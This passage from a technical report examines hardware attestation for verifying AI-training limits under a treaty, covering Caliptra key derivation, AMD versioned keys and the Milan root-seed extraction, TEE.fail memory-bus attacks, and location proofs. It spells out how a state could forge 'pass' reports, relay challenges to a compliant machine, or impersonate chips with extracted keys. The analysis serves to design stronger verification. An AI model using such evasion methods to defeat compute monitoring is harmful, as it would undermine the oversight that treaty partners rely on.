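S₂ = KDF(S₁, 5d07…)

The boot key comes from S₁ and the attestation key from S₂. The device identity key signs the boot key's certificate, and the boot key signs the attestation key's certificate. Now someone changes one byte of the boot firmware and gets the chip to run the altered version. The public keys in this table are invented and shortened.

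| Item | Approved boot firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | 7e21… | 7e21… |
| Boot firmware hash | a41b… | d6f2… |
| Boot key | 3c90… | 88e7… |
| Accelerator firmware hash | 5d07… | 5d07… |
| Attestation key | f15a… | 0b3d… |

The accelerator firmware is the same, but its key has changed because S₁ is one of the inputs to S₂. Every later layer would get a new key and certificate for the same reason. The device identity certificate remains valid, so the verifying state can tell that this is still chip 4471. The hash d6f2… in the boot key's certificate shows that the chip's boot firmware has changed.

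The altered boot firmware can still falsify the measurement of the layer above it. It measures the accelerator firmware and signs the next certificate, so it could load a tampered version and record 5d07… anyway. It cannot change the record of its own hash, because the permanent code measured it and signed the result before running it. It also can't recover the old attestation key, since it never receives S₀. The verifying state therefore has to check the certificates from the bottom up and ignore everything above the first bad hash.

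This protection fails if updatable code can access the device identity key. The Graphcore prototype derives that key in an updatable bootloader to keep the permanent code simple. Vaswani and colleagues point out that a malicious bootloader could use the key to certify itself as a different version. They rely on firmware signatures to keep such a bootloader off the chip, and describe a stronger design that derives the key in permanent code. In Caliptra, only the permanent code can use the device identity key.

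Caliptra also derives the attestation key from settings such as whether debugging is locked and which keys the chip accepts for firmware signatures. An operator who opens the debug port therefore can't keep the old attestation key, and Caliptra clears its secrets before the port opens.

Someone who changed a byte would also have to get past a signature check. Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from both the chipmaker and the owner. If the chip has a hash of the owner's public key in its fuses, Caliptra refuses any firmware without a matching owner signature. A treaty could reserve the owner's signing role for an inspectorate, and the chipmaker would then need the inspectorate's consent to change Caliptra's firmware. Neither government has this power over an H100. The disadvantage is that the inspectorate could also delay an urgent security fix.

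### Updates between restarts

Caliptra can replace its own firmware without restarting the chip. If it recorded only the current version, a device that had moved from version A to B to C would look the same as one that had moved straight from A to C, even if B had a serious flaw. Caliptra therefore also keeps a cumulative value, updated each time new firmware loads:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

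The device sends this value with a log of the firmware it has run. The verifying state recalculates the value from the log and checks whether the two match. Firmware B cannot remove itself from the history, because the hardware lets firmware add to the value but not restore an earlier one.

The history restarts after a full power-down. An operator could run B for most of a month, switch the machine off and start it with C, and the history would then show only C. A treaty that relied on this feature would have to require a report before each planned shutdown and decide how to treat unplanned ones.

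Faults in the permanent code can defeat the whole procedure. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass…* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in version 2.1 that could let altered firmware run while attestation still reported the approved hash.

### Field entropy: a second identity after delivery

The device identity key has a weakness that no later step can repair. Anyone who copied the secret at the factory can compute the key for as long as the chip exists. Caliptra's response is field entropy, extra randomness that the owner burns into spare fuses after the chip arrives. At the next reset, the chip uses it to derive a second identity:

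field secret = KDF(secret behind the device identity key, field entropy)

Caliptra derives the field identity key from this new secret, and then derives the boot and attestation keys from it. A thief who has only the factory secret can't compute any of these keys.

But the thief can still sign with the device identity key, including a certificate for a false field identity key. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on such a certificate alone when they first register a chip. They also need a procedure to confirm that they are dealing with the real device. Afterwards they should accept only the field identity key they registered, even if the device identity key certifies another. Caliptra has no general service for revoking field identity certificates, so CHIPS Alliance suggests that owners keep a list of the ones they accept.

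In a treaty, inspectors could record the field identity key of accelerator 4471, and the verifying state could then check later reports against its own list instead of the chipmaker's certificates. A chipmaker that kept a copy of every factory secret, or a government that stole them, would then also need the field entropy to create a second 4471.

The benefit depends on who programs the fuses. If the inspected state does it alone, it gains protection from a foreign chipmaker that might frame it with a false "fail". The verifying state gains little if the chips are domestic, since the inspected state would know the field entropy and could get the factory secrets from its own company, which would let it impersonate the chips. If inspectors program the fuses alone, they could impersonate the chips if they had access to the factory secrets.

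The two states could instead each program half of Caliptra's 32 bytes of field entropy. The specification describes these in one place as four slots of eight bytes and in another as two of sixteen. Either way, each state could contribute 16 bytes (128 bits), which is too much to guess. Since all the slots feed into the field secret, neither state could compute the key alone, even with a stolen factory secret. Each would have to keep its half hidden from the other while programming it, on equipment that both had examined. They would also have to assume that the inspected state could not read the fuses later.

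At five minutes a chip, programming 100,000 accelerators would take about 8,300 hours, which is considerable but not impossible. A bigger problem is that the fuses can be written only once. CHIPS Alliance intends field entropy mainly for buyers of new parts and doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to find unused slots, so accelerators already in service when a treaty took effect might have none left. At the October 2026 summit, Microsoft engineers were due to describe a way to refresh a chip's identity without a large store of fuses.

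OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, handles a change of ownership differently. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a scheme in which the chip combines its original keys with an owner seed when it changes hands. Because the seed is in rewritable flash memory, the scheme may suit a chip that comes under inspection late in its life. However, the chip's manufacturer provisions the seed, so a treaty would have to transfer that job to someone else. OpenTitan also includes a hash of the permanent code in its first derivation, so two chips with different permanent code would have different identities even if they started with the same root key.

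### What a matching hash says about the code

A matching measurement shows only that the chip loaded a file the chipmaker approved, and the chipmaker could have approved firmware that always signs "pass". To learn what the firmware does, the verifying state first needs its source code. Its reviewers can then look for faults and hidden functions, which is more realistic for Caliptra than for a complete accelerator because the project keeps its scope small. But the chip runs a compiled file, and the reviewers need to know that this file came from the source they read, because a dishonest company could publish clean source and ship something else.

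Reproducible builds address this problem. The parties agree on a version of the source and the exact tools for compiling it. Engineers also have to remove anything that varies between computers, such as timestamps and folder names. Each party then compiles the firmware on its own machines. If both get a file with the hash 5d07…, and the chip reports 5d07…, the chip loaded firmware built from the source they reviewed. Caliptra's firmware files include an identifier for their source version, so the parties know which version to compile, but they still have to rebuild the file to confirm that the identifier is correct.

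*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions inside a protected H100 machine, so that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model. Anyone can rebuild the machine's public software, and a single honest rebuilder who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. In a treaty, both governments could do the rebuilding, so neither would have to rely on the other's result. Both could still miss a well-hidden flaw in the source, or use a compiler that inserted one.

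A public log makes it harder for the chipmaker to prepare special firmware for one country. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed. The verifying state would accept a firmware hash as a reference value only if it appeared in the log. The chipmaker could still sign a malicious version, but it would have to publish the hash where every other customer and government could ask about it.

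The October 2026 summit programme also includes a proposal from engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense to log firmware in this way, one package at a time. It covers firmware for the controller that manages a server, not for the accelerator. The system hashes the packages in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash represents the whole set. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, proving that one entry belongs to a set of a million takes about 20 hashes. Two governments using such a log would also have to compare their final hashes, in case the log's operator was showing them different versions.

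### Layers that remain closed

No current system lets a state check every layer like this. In the Gemini test, the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) and the firmware of its security processor were closed, so Trask and colleagues had to trust AMD or Intel for both. But they point out that a verifier can refuse old versions of these layers, because the processor ties the versions to the key that signs its report. They add that a cloud operator can't use the layers to target one customer, because they are identical for every user.

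The argument about identical layers is persuasive for cloud customers but much weaker between states. A government could have the same hidden function put in every copy of the microcode and use it only against its rival. Trask and colleagues also base their guarantee on the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer having little reason to collude, but under a treaty both might answer to the same government.

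A chip with Caliptra inside would also have closed parts. In what CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, the chipmaker's own boot code measures the first piece of the chip's firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra, which stores it and later signs it. If the closed boot code sent the hash 5d07… but ran different firmware, the report would contain a false measurement with a genuine signature. In subsystem mode, Caliptra itself measures and approves the firmware of the chip's control processor before that firmware runs. This is an improvement, but the control processor then distributes the accelerator's remaining firmware using code written by the chipmaker.

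Similarly, published circuit descriptions show what the chip should contain, but a factory could add hidden circuits that no hash would reveal.

### What the specification excludes

CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the chip's package or strip away its layers from Caliptra's threat model. It also leaves the physical design of countermeasures to the chipmaker and does not cover security at the factory. These limits are reasonable for a component that many companies will build into different products. But a treaty would have to deal with attackers who can open the chip, strip away its layers and tamper with it at the factory.

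The specification requires Caliptra to resist some physical attacks, including attempts to disturb its power or clock and attempts to infer secrets from its power consumption. The fuses should be so hard to read that an attacker destroys the chip in the process. CHIPS Alliance gives priority to stopping attackers from extracting secrets without breaking the chip, because they could then impersonate a chip that is still in service.

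That priority also makes sense for a treaty. If the inspected state can read the secrets of accelerator 4471 without damaging it, the chip can train a forbidden model while a laptop uses those secrets to sign "pass". If reading them destroys the chip, the state loses one accelerator for each identity it extracts. It would then have to fill the empty place with an undeclared accelerator that it could have used secretly elsewhere. Destructive extraction would therefore be an expensive way to cheat on a large scale, provided that each chip's secret was independent of the others.

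CHIPS Alliance says a thief who has a destroyed chip's identity would usually have to slip counterfeit devices into the supply chain, which it calls "a very powerful adversary model". The inspected state would not need to, because it already controls the building where the chip is supposed to be. CHIPS Alliance also considers it difficult to pick out Caliptra's tiny signals from the activity of a much larger processor, and asks for protection only against "extremely resourceful attackers". A national laboratory with years of access and plenty of spare chips would be such an attacker.

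CHIPS Alliance gives chipmakers questions to consider about their factories, such as whether anyone could inject the same secret into several devices. It expects chipmakers to take the answers seriously because device identities protect their own returns process and their customers' confidential computing. An order from a chipmaker's government might override those commercial motives.

A partial remedy would be to finalize the list of genuine chips early. In one of Google's methods, the manufacturer keeps a database with a hash of each device's public key, and the certificate authority certifies only keys in the database. If both states received a copy when each batch left the factory, the company could not later add a fictitious accelerator to that batch without being noticed. It could still include false entries from the start, but inspectors could check the list against the physical chips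 when they visited to program the field entropy.

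## AMD's versioned keys: recovering from bad firmware and losing the root secret

Chipmakers regularly approve firmware and later find security flaws in it. In May 2026, for example, AMD (2026) listed vulnerabilities in the security processor inside its EPYC server chips and provided new firmware to fix them. At least one of the flaws might have let an attacker run their own code on that processor. Over a treaty lasting many years, chipmakers would announce many such flaws, and after each announcement the verifying state would need a reason to trust the repaired chips again.

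AMD's recent server chips have a method for recovering from bad firmware. It handles ordinary firmware flaws well but fails completely if an attacker learns one secret number inside the chip. These chips can also host an H100 in confidential mode, so their reports already form part of some accelerators' attestation.

### One key for the life of the chip

The first two generations of EPYC signed with a single permanent key. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) points out that this key stayed valid after firmware updates. Customers could set a minimum firmware version, but the check relied on the version the chip reported for itself, according to AMD's white paper on the newer design (2020). A thief who got the key through a flaw in version 8 could therefore sign a message claiming version 12, or any version AMD released later. Even if AMD fixed the flaw, nobody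 could tell a repaired chip's signature from the thief's.

### Counting down from 255

Since the Milan generation, introduced in 2021, AMD's chips have derived a separate signing key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, for each security version of their firmware. The security version is a whole number from 0 to 255 that AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. The chip derives each key from a root seed, a secret unique to that chip and fixed in its fuses.

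Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, set out the calculation. When the chip starts, its permanent boot code hashes the root seed over and over, and the firmware receives only the result:

seed for version v = root seed hashed (255 − v) times

Firmware at version 12 receives the root seed hashed 243 times, and firmware at version 8 receives it hashed 247 times. Version 12 can therefore compute version 8's seed by hashing its own four more times. Going the other way would require reversing four hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse even one. The boot code is supposed to block access to the root seed before any updatable firmware runs, so flawed firmware should be able to leak only its own seed and those of earlier versions.

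AMD's Milan chips repeat this for several components, each with its own version: the security processor's bootloader and operating system, the firmware that signs reports, and the main processor's microcode. Each stage puts a fixed string of zeros in front of its result and hashes it once more to make the starting seed for the next stage. The zeros keep that seed separate from the values in the countdown. The final key depends on every version, so a single outdated component changes it.

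AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older keys. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), this allows secrets to move from an earlier version to the current one. A protected virtual machine can request a storage key derived from the chip's versioned key. If new firmware could not recompute the old key, a security update could leave the virtual machine unable to read its data.

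### What a minimum version protects

Suppose firmware version 8 has a serious flaw and version 12 fixes it. The verifying state announces that it will reject any report from a version below 12. An attacker who exploited the flaw has version 8's seed. If they sign a report labeled version 8, the state rejects it. If they label it version 12, the signature fails because they can't compute version 12's key. A chip that updates to version 12 receives a seed that the attacker never had, so the state can trust it again without sending an inspector or replacing any hardware.

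AMD publishes minimum versions for its customers to enforce. For a flaw fixed in late 2025, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists minimums of 29 on Milan, 28 on its successor Genoa, and 5 on Genoa's successor Turin.

The update doesn't make earlier records trustworthy. If AMD disclosed a flaw on day 20 of a thirty-day training limit and the operator installed the fix on day 22, the count for the first 22 days would remain doubtful, because an operator who already knew about the flaw could have used it to make the old firmware record anything.

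The verifying state also has to check the right number, because an AMD report contains several. Operators can install new firmware provisionally and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Until they commit to the update, the chip won't sign with the new version's key. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a set of AMD conference slides, distinguishes three versions:

- The current version is the one running now.
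- The committed version is the limit below which the firmware should not roll back.
- The reported version is the one whose key signs the report.

Powell suggests using the committed version to judge whether the firmware fixes all the flaws the customer cares about, which is sensible if the signing key is safe. But the signature proves only the reported version. Someone with version 8's stolen seed could sign a report that lists 8 as the reported version and 12 as the committed version. A state dealing with a hostile owner should therefore apply its minimum to the reported version first, which is how *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the check.

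### AMD's certificates and its probable copy of the seed

A valid signature still has to trace back to AMD. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes three levels of keys.

| Key | Scope | What it signs | Certificate valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD root key | One product family, such as Milan | Its own certificate and the product-family key's | 25 years |
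| Product-family key | One product family | Certificates for chip keys | 25 years |
| Versioned chip key | One chip at one combination of versions | Attestation reports | 7 years |

AMD supplies the certificates online through its key distribution service. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, AMD is the endorser, and IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes the service as where AMD distributes its endorsements. The verifying state sends the product family, the chip's identifier and the reported versions. AMD returns the certificate for that chip's key at those versions, and the state uses it to check the report's signature.

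The state can store the certificate and use it until the versions change, so routine checks needn't reveal to AMD which chips an inspectorate is examining. AMD also describes how customers can fetch certificates for unreleased firmware, but the error messages listed in the same document suggest the service might refuse such a request.

The service creates each certificate on request, so AMD must know the chip's public key for whichever versions the request specifies. On Milan, the permitted values allow 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, or about 537 million possible keys per chip. AMD probably keeps each chip's root seed, or something equally powerful, and derives keys as needed, rather than having calculated and stored them all at the factory.

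AMD's procedure for delivering shared keys to cloud companies also suggests that it keeps a copy of chip secrets, because it encrypts those keys for a particular machine with a transport key derived from a secret unique to that chip. A verifying state should therefore assume that AMD, or a government able to compel it, could sign a report as any of these processors. Caliptra's first version had the same factory-copy problem, but AMD would have to keep using its copy for as long as it issued certificates.

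### The Milan extraction and AMD's response

In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting the root seed on Milan processors. They did not demonstrate this on Genoa or Turin.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a brief dated 12 May, covers a flaw in how some chips load firmware. AMD calls the attack an old one that it mitigated in 2021, and says it is not possible on later Milan firmware. The brief applies to the EPYC 7003 series (the server chips of the Milan generation), their embedded versions, and the Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX series. AMD lists no corrected firmware for the Threadripper chips. It recommends security controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the storage the machine starts from. The brief does not mention the root seed, whose exposure Shen and Qin reported separately on 8 April. Their paper includes AMD's response to that report.

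### What someone with the seed can forge

Suppose accelerator 4471 used AMD's scheme and the inspected state extracted its root seed. The state could calculate the signing key for every version from 0 to 255, including versions AMD had not yet written. It could then sign a false "pass" that matched the certificates AMD issues for the real 4471. It could also fill in every other field in the report, including the nonce and the counter, with the value the verifying state expected, so those fields would not reveal the forgery.

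New firmware would not restore trust. Version 13's seed is the root seed hashed 242 times, so the forger could calculate it as soon as AMD released the update. If the verifying state raised its minimum version to 13, or even to 200, the forger could still meet it. Corrected firmware might protect a chip whose root seed had not yet been extracted. But a chip cannot replace the seed in its fuses, and its reports would look the same whether or not someone had already copied that seed.

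Old reports would need more careful treatment. Suppose the verifying state received a report on 3 March, four seconds after sending a nonce, and the inspected state extracted the seed on 1 June. The March report is still good evidence, because nobody outside AMD could have forged it at the time. But the inspected state is unlikely to disclose when it extracted the seed. The date of a scientific paper describing the weakness doesn't establish when the first extraction happened either, because someone else may have found the same weakness earlier, and Milan chips had been on the market for about five years by May 2026.

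The verifying state would need other evidence of how long the seed stayed secret, such as a record that the chip was under an inspector's seal until April. It should give no weight to a "March report" that the inspected state first produced in July, because anyone with the seed could sign such a report at any time. If the accelerator had kept its running total on disk, protected by a storage key derived from the same seed, a forger might be able to rewrite that total too.

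### How far one loss spreads

Each chip has its own root seed, and knowing one doesn't help an attacker calculate another, so losing accelerator 4471's seed would not by itself let anyone impersonate accelerator 4472. The verifying state could add 4471's identifier to its own list of rejected chips and keep accepting the others.

It would need its own list because AMD's chip certificates all have the serial number zero. A standard revocation list identifies each certificate by its issuer and serial number, so it can't single out one of these chips. AMD could revoke the certificate for the whole Milan product family, but then every uncompromised Milan processor would fail attestation too.

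AMD also offers cloud companies a signing key that does not identify individual chips. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and product family, so many machines sign with the same key. The table shows how the damage grows as an attacker steals secrets further up the chain.

| Stolen secret | Reports the thief could sign | What the verifying state could still do |
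|---|---|---|
| One chip's seed for version 8 | That chip at version 8 or earlier | Require a later version |
| One chip's root seed | That chip at any version | Reject the chip's identifier |
| A cloud company's shared seed | Any of the company's machines in that product family, at any version | Accept only keys unique to a chip |
| The private product-family key | Any chip in the family, including invented ones | Compare keys with a list made before the theft |

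If AMD does keep copies of the root seeds, anyone who stole them could impersonate every chip they belonged to. Comparing keys with an old list would not help, because the keys would be genuine. Shared keys are also a problem under a treaty because their certificates name the cloud company instead of the chip, so one machine could answer for several.

### Version numbers or firmware hashes

DICE, the method Caliptra uses, derives keys from the hash of the firmware instead of a version number. This changes what happens when firmware is updated or a key is stolen.

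| Situation | AMD's versioned keys | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| The chip receives a security update | New firmware can calculate the old key and read old data | New firmware can't calculate the old key, so data encrypted with it has to be transferred before the update |
| Two firmware files share a security version | Same key | Different keys |
| The owner reinstalls flawed firmware | A minimum version excludes it | The verifying state must have removed its hash from the approved list |
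| A flaw leaks one version's secret | Keys for that version and all earlier ones are exposed | Keys for that firmware and the layers above it are exposed |
| The chip needs a certificate for its new key | AMD issues it | The layer below issues it inside the chip |
| The root secret leaks | All versions are exposed | All firmware is exposed |

AMD's method suits cloud companies, which want updates to go smoothly and already rely on AMD to decide which firmware is safe. A verifying state might not want to leave that decision to AMD. A rule that accepts "29 or above" also accepts version 30 on the day AMD signs it, before the state's experts have seen it. AMD could also produce a special build for one country and label it version 29. AMD's attestation reports give version numbers for the platform's firmware but no hash of the file, so the state could not check that a chip was running the build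 it had reproduced from source.

Versioned keys also make old records less secure. If a flaw in version 12 leaks its seed, a thief can calculate version 8's key and sign reports that appear to date from when the chip ran version 8. With DICE, a thief who stole the newer firmware's secret could not calculate the older firmware's key.

A treaty chip could use both methods, encrypting its stored records with versioned keys so that an update did not erase a month's count, and signing its verdicts with a DICE key so that the verifying state knew exactly which firmware had started. The combination would still depend on a root secret, and designers would have to derive the two kinds of key separately so that a leak from one could not undermine the other.

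### When the owner wants the seed

Asad and colleagues note that AMD's design, like other commercial ones, depends on the cloud company not physically attacking its own running machines. In its security notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, AMD places an attack outside its threat model because the attack requires physical access, though AMD released a fix as an extra precaution.

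Under a treaty, the owner would benefit most from copying the seed. AMD's advice to prevent unauthorised changes to a machine's start-up storage would achieve little, because the owner decides which changes are authorised. A firmware fix is also of limited use if the owner can choose when to install it or has already extracted the seed.

Independent seeds stop a thief with one chip from impersonating a data centre, but they give less protection against the inspected state, which holds every chip in the data centre. If extraction left the chips working, took ten minutes each and could run on a hundred chips at once, the state could copy the seeds of 100,000 accelerators in about a week. Once anyone had demonstrated such an extraction on one accelerator, the verifying state would have to doubt every accelerator of that model that the inspected state had held without supervision.

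Shen and Qin, who have already shown this kind of skill, work at a state institution, the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They reported their findings to AMD before publishing, but a government laboratory working for the inspected state would have strong reason to keep such a discovery secret.

A published extraction would also help an inspected state deny a violation. If accelerator 4471 signed "fail", its owner could say that the chipmaker or the verifying state had copied the seed and forged the result. That claim would be hard to disprove under AMD's present system if the company keeps the seeds.

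Caliptra's field entropy could offer a partial remedy, since inspectors could use it to give a chip a new identity after a leak. This would work only if the same weakness did not also expose the new secret. If the weakness was in the chip's permanent code or circuits, no update could remove it, and the parties would have to replace the chip or stop relying on its signature. They would need to agree in advance who pays for replacements and how inspectors check the work in the meantime, because the inspected state would have little reason to hurry once its rival could no longer trust the reports.

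## Confidential servers in the owner's hands: physical attacks and proof of location

Some processors hold their signing key in ordinary memory while they use it, so a server's owner can sometimes get the key without reading it out of the chip's fuses. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. According to their summary, *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), they obtained attestation keys from current Intel servers that Intel's system rated fully up to date. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, needed equipment costing $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), but worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

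With an extracted key, the researchers could sign any report as if it came from a protected Intel machine. They also got around Nvidia's attestation, because an H100 in confidential mode depends on a protected virtual machine on the host, and someone who can forge the host's report can lie about which GPU is attached to it. The researchers presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's check while running a language-model interface with no protection.

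The researchers did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU, and the report they borrowed was genuine but came from the wrong machine. This somewhat limits the damage to a treaty, because a verdict that accelerator 4471 computed and signed internally would still have come from 4471. But a rule that relied on the host to identify the training program would fail. The commercial network that Patidar and colleagues describe uses an Intel signature to tie each GPU to its host, and that link is worthless once the owner can forge the signature.

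On AMD's newest servers, the researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This leak is serious for the program's user, but less serious than a leak of the chip's own attestation key.

### Why vendors exclude the owner

Server processors encrypt the data they send to memory. Intel's earlier protected mode, for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write so that the same data looked different each time, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this variation, along with the checks that detect altered or outdated data, to protect as much as a terabyte on servers. The same data written to the same address now produces the same encrypted text, and an observer can learn from the repetition.

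Intel (2026) sets out the remaining protection in a technical paper revised in April.

| Protection for memory | Against hostile software | Against physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | None, or partial in the stronger of two modes |
| Detecting old data put back in place | Yes | None |

AMD and Intel both responded to TEE.fail by saying that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a related physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the researchers extended their work to the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon server chips and the newer Xeon 6.

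Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". That is a fair complaint about how many customers use these products, but excluding physical attacks makes commercial sense because cloud providers have a reputation to protect, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues. An inspected state has no customers to lose and might gain a hidden training run worth billions of dollars.

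### Hardware changes by late 2026

Chips already in service will stay vulnerable because, as Intel told the researchers, a microcode update could not change the encryption engine. In its technical paper, Intel suggests that software vary the data on every write, which helps but uses more memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel dropped its stronger design for performance reasons.

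Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection inside it, according to VentureBeat. This should make tapping the links between GPUs less useful. But the Intel and AMD servers that the researchers attacked also encrypted their memory, so protection depends on whether the same data is encrypted differently each time it is written and whether the processor detects old data put back. The TEE.fail experiments don't show whether Vera is vulnerable, because Nvidia lists a different type of memory for the Vera host processor than the type they tested.

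### Borrowed reports and forged ones

Suppose the inspected state declares a data centre with 1,000 accelerators. It keeps one machine compliant and uses the other 999 for forbidden training. When a nonce arrives for any of the 1,000, software forwards it to the compliant machine and sends back the reply. Each report is genuine and fresh. All 1,000 checks pass if the verifying state accepts any approved machine, or if the certificates name only the owner, as those for AMD's shared cloud keys do.

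An extracted key is more dangerous because the forger needs no honest machine and can sign whatever measurements the verifying state expects. The Intel key extracted in TEE.fail can also certify new attestation keys. A forger could make a different attestation key for each of 1,000 servers, and the keys would look unrelated until someone traced them to the same processor certificate.

The obvious first defence is a list with one identity for each declared chip. An uncompromised machine could then attest only to its own identity, and a state that wanted 1,000 false identities would have to extract 1,000 keys. The extra work may not be enough to prevent cheating. Schneier's post quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack". Even if each server took an hour including preparation, ten technicians could process 1,000 servers in 100 hours.

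A verifying state could add three further checks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look for repeated identities | One machine or key answering for several declared chips | A copied key that signs while the original chip stays silent |
| Challenge every chip at once | An honest machine too slow to answer for the others | Extracted keys on an ordinary computer, which can sign thousands of messages a second |
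| Limit the response time | A reply from far away | A reply from the next building, or from a copied key on site |

Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public register of attestation keys so that duplicates can be spotted. In a treaty, the report counter would also help expose them, because if chip 4471 and a forger with its key both signed reports, two reports would eventually carry the same number. The owner can avoid this by never letting the real chip sign reports.

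Simultaneous challenges would be more useful if each reply required a calculation that filled the accelerator's memory and needed its full speed. Neither a single uncompromised machine nor a laptop with 1,000 stolen keys could do 1,000 of these at once. The inspected state would need real accelerators to answer, though these might be undeclared. Every challenge would also interrupt legitimate work.

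### How far a response time can reach

A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which gives a limit on distance:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

A reply within one millisecond must have come from no more than 100 kilometres away. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used this limit to locate a rented Nvidia B200 with 169 measuring points around the world. The nearest point recorded 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 kilometres of it. After discarding one point with an impossible reading, they placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They could place an older V100, whose nearest measuring point was farther away, only to within 270 kilometres.

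The owner can delay a signal but can't make it arrive sooner, so a quick reply is evidence that something is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is elsewhere. A margin of 44 kilometres may be good enough for export control, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. It can't distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one across town, because one kilometre adds only about ten microseconds to the round trip, which ordinary network delays would hide.

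The time a chip needs to sign also adds slack to the response deadline. Sakurai cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a physical trusted platform module (TPM), and a verifying state would have to allow at least that long. A forger with an extracted key might sign in one millisecond, which would leave enough time to relay the messages to and from anywhere on Earth.

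Distance limits also locate only the equipment that replies. In the B200 test, the measuring points timed replies from the host's network port. If the host could have forwarded work to the GPU over a fast private line, the result is weak evidence of where the GPU was.

### TEE Anchor: the organisation vouches for its machines

Sakurai's proposal is meant for a customer who trusts an organisation to guard its servers. When the organisation installs a server, it extracts the processor's unique identifier from evidence that traces back to the chipmaker, then signs a certificate containing that identifier. Later the customer runs the usual attestation and compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. If an attacker uses a machine at home, the identifiers don't match.

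This works even if the attacker has extracted the home machine's attestation key, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to the home machine's identifier. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on two Intel systems. These tests measured speed, so the case for security still depends on the argument about identifiers.

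That argument explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Under a treaty, the inspected state would be that organisation. The state's certificate for 4471 would correctly confirm that 4471 was in its custody, which is what worries the verifying state.

### Proof of Cloud: binding the workload to a data centre

Rezabek and colleagues use a second chip. Each server has a TPM, and the cloud provider certifies that this TPM belongs to a machine in its data centre. The method, which they call Data Center Execution Assurance, has four steps in its stronger version:

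1. As the server starts, its hardware records measurements of the host's software in the physical TPM.
2. A software TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones. The physical TPM vouches for this key.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the software TPM's public key in the report that the Intel processor signs.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, receives both reports, and checks that the hash matches and that both describe the same software.

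The design is meant to stop an attacker who runs the workload on one machine but submits the TPM report of an honest machine in the cloud. That report would be signed with a different key, so its hash wouldn't match. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud and proved mathematically that it ties the workload to the certified machine, even if the attacker controls all the host's software.

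The proof assumes that the provider doesn't tamper with its hardware and that nobody can forge the processor's signature. TEE.fail undermines the second assumption. The hash in step 3 is inside the Intel-signed report, so a forger with an extracted Intel key could insert the hash of any TPM key whose reports they could obtain. The verifier would also need a list that pairs each TPM with a particular processor. The first assumption also fails under a treaty, because the provider is the suspect. The inspected state could certify a TPM in one building and keep it wired to a server in another.

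### When inspectors sign instead

Both designs become more useful if an inspectorate vouches for the machines. Inspectors would find each declared machine, read its identifier using equipment they had brought, and sign the endorsement with their own key. The inspected state could no longer add a machine by itself, and a report borrowed from an unlisted machine would fail verification.

Intel has already published software for one part of this, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which are signed statements that a given Intel machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a draft format in which the signer and the owner can be different bodies, so an inspectorate could endorse machines that the inspected state owns. The default lifetime of five years would be much too long, especially because the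 format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Inspectors could instead issue endorsements that expire soon after their next planned visit.

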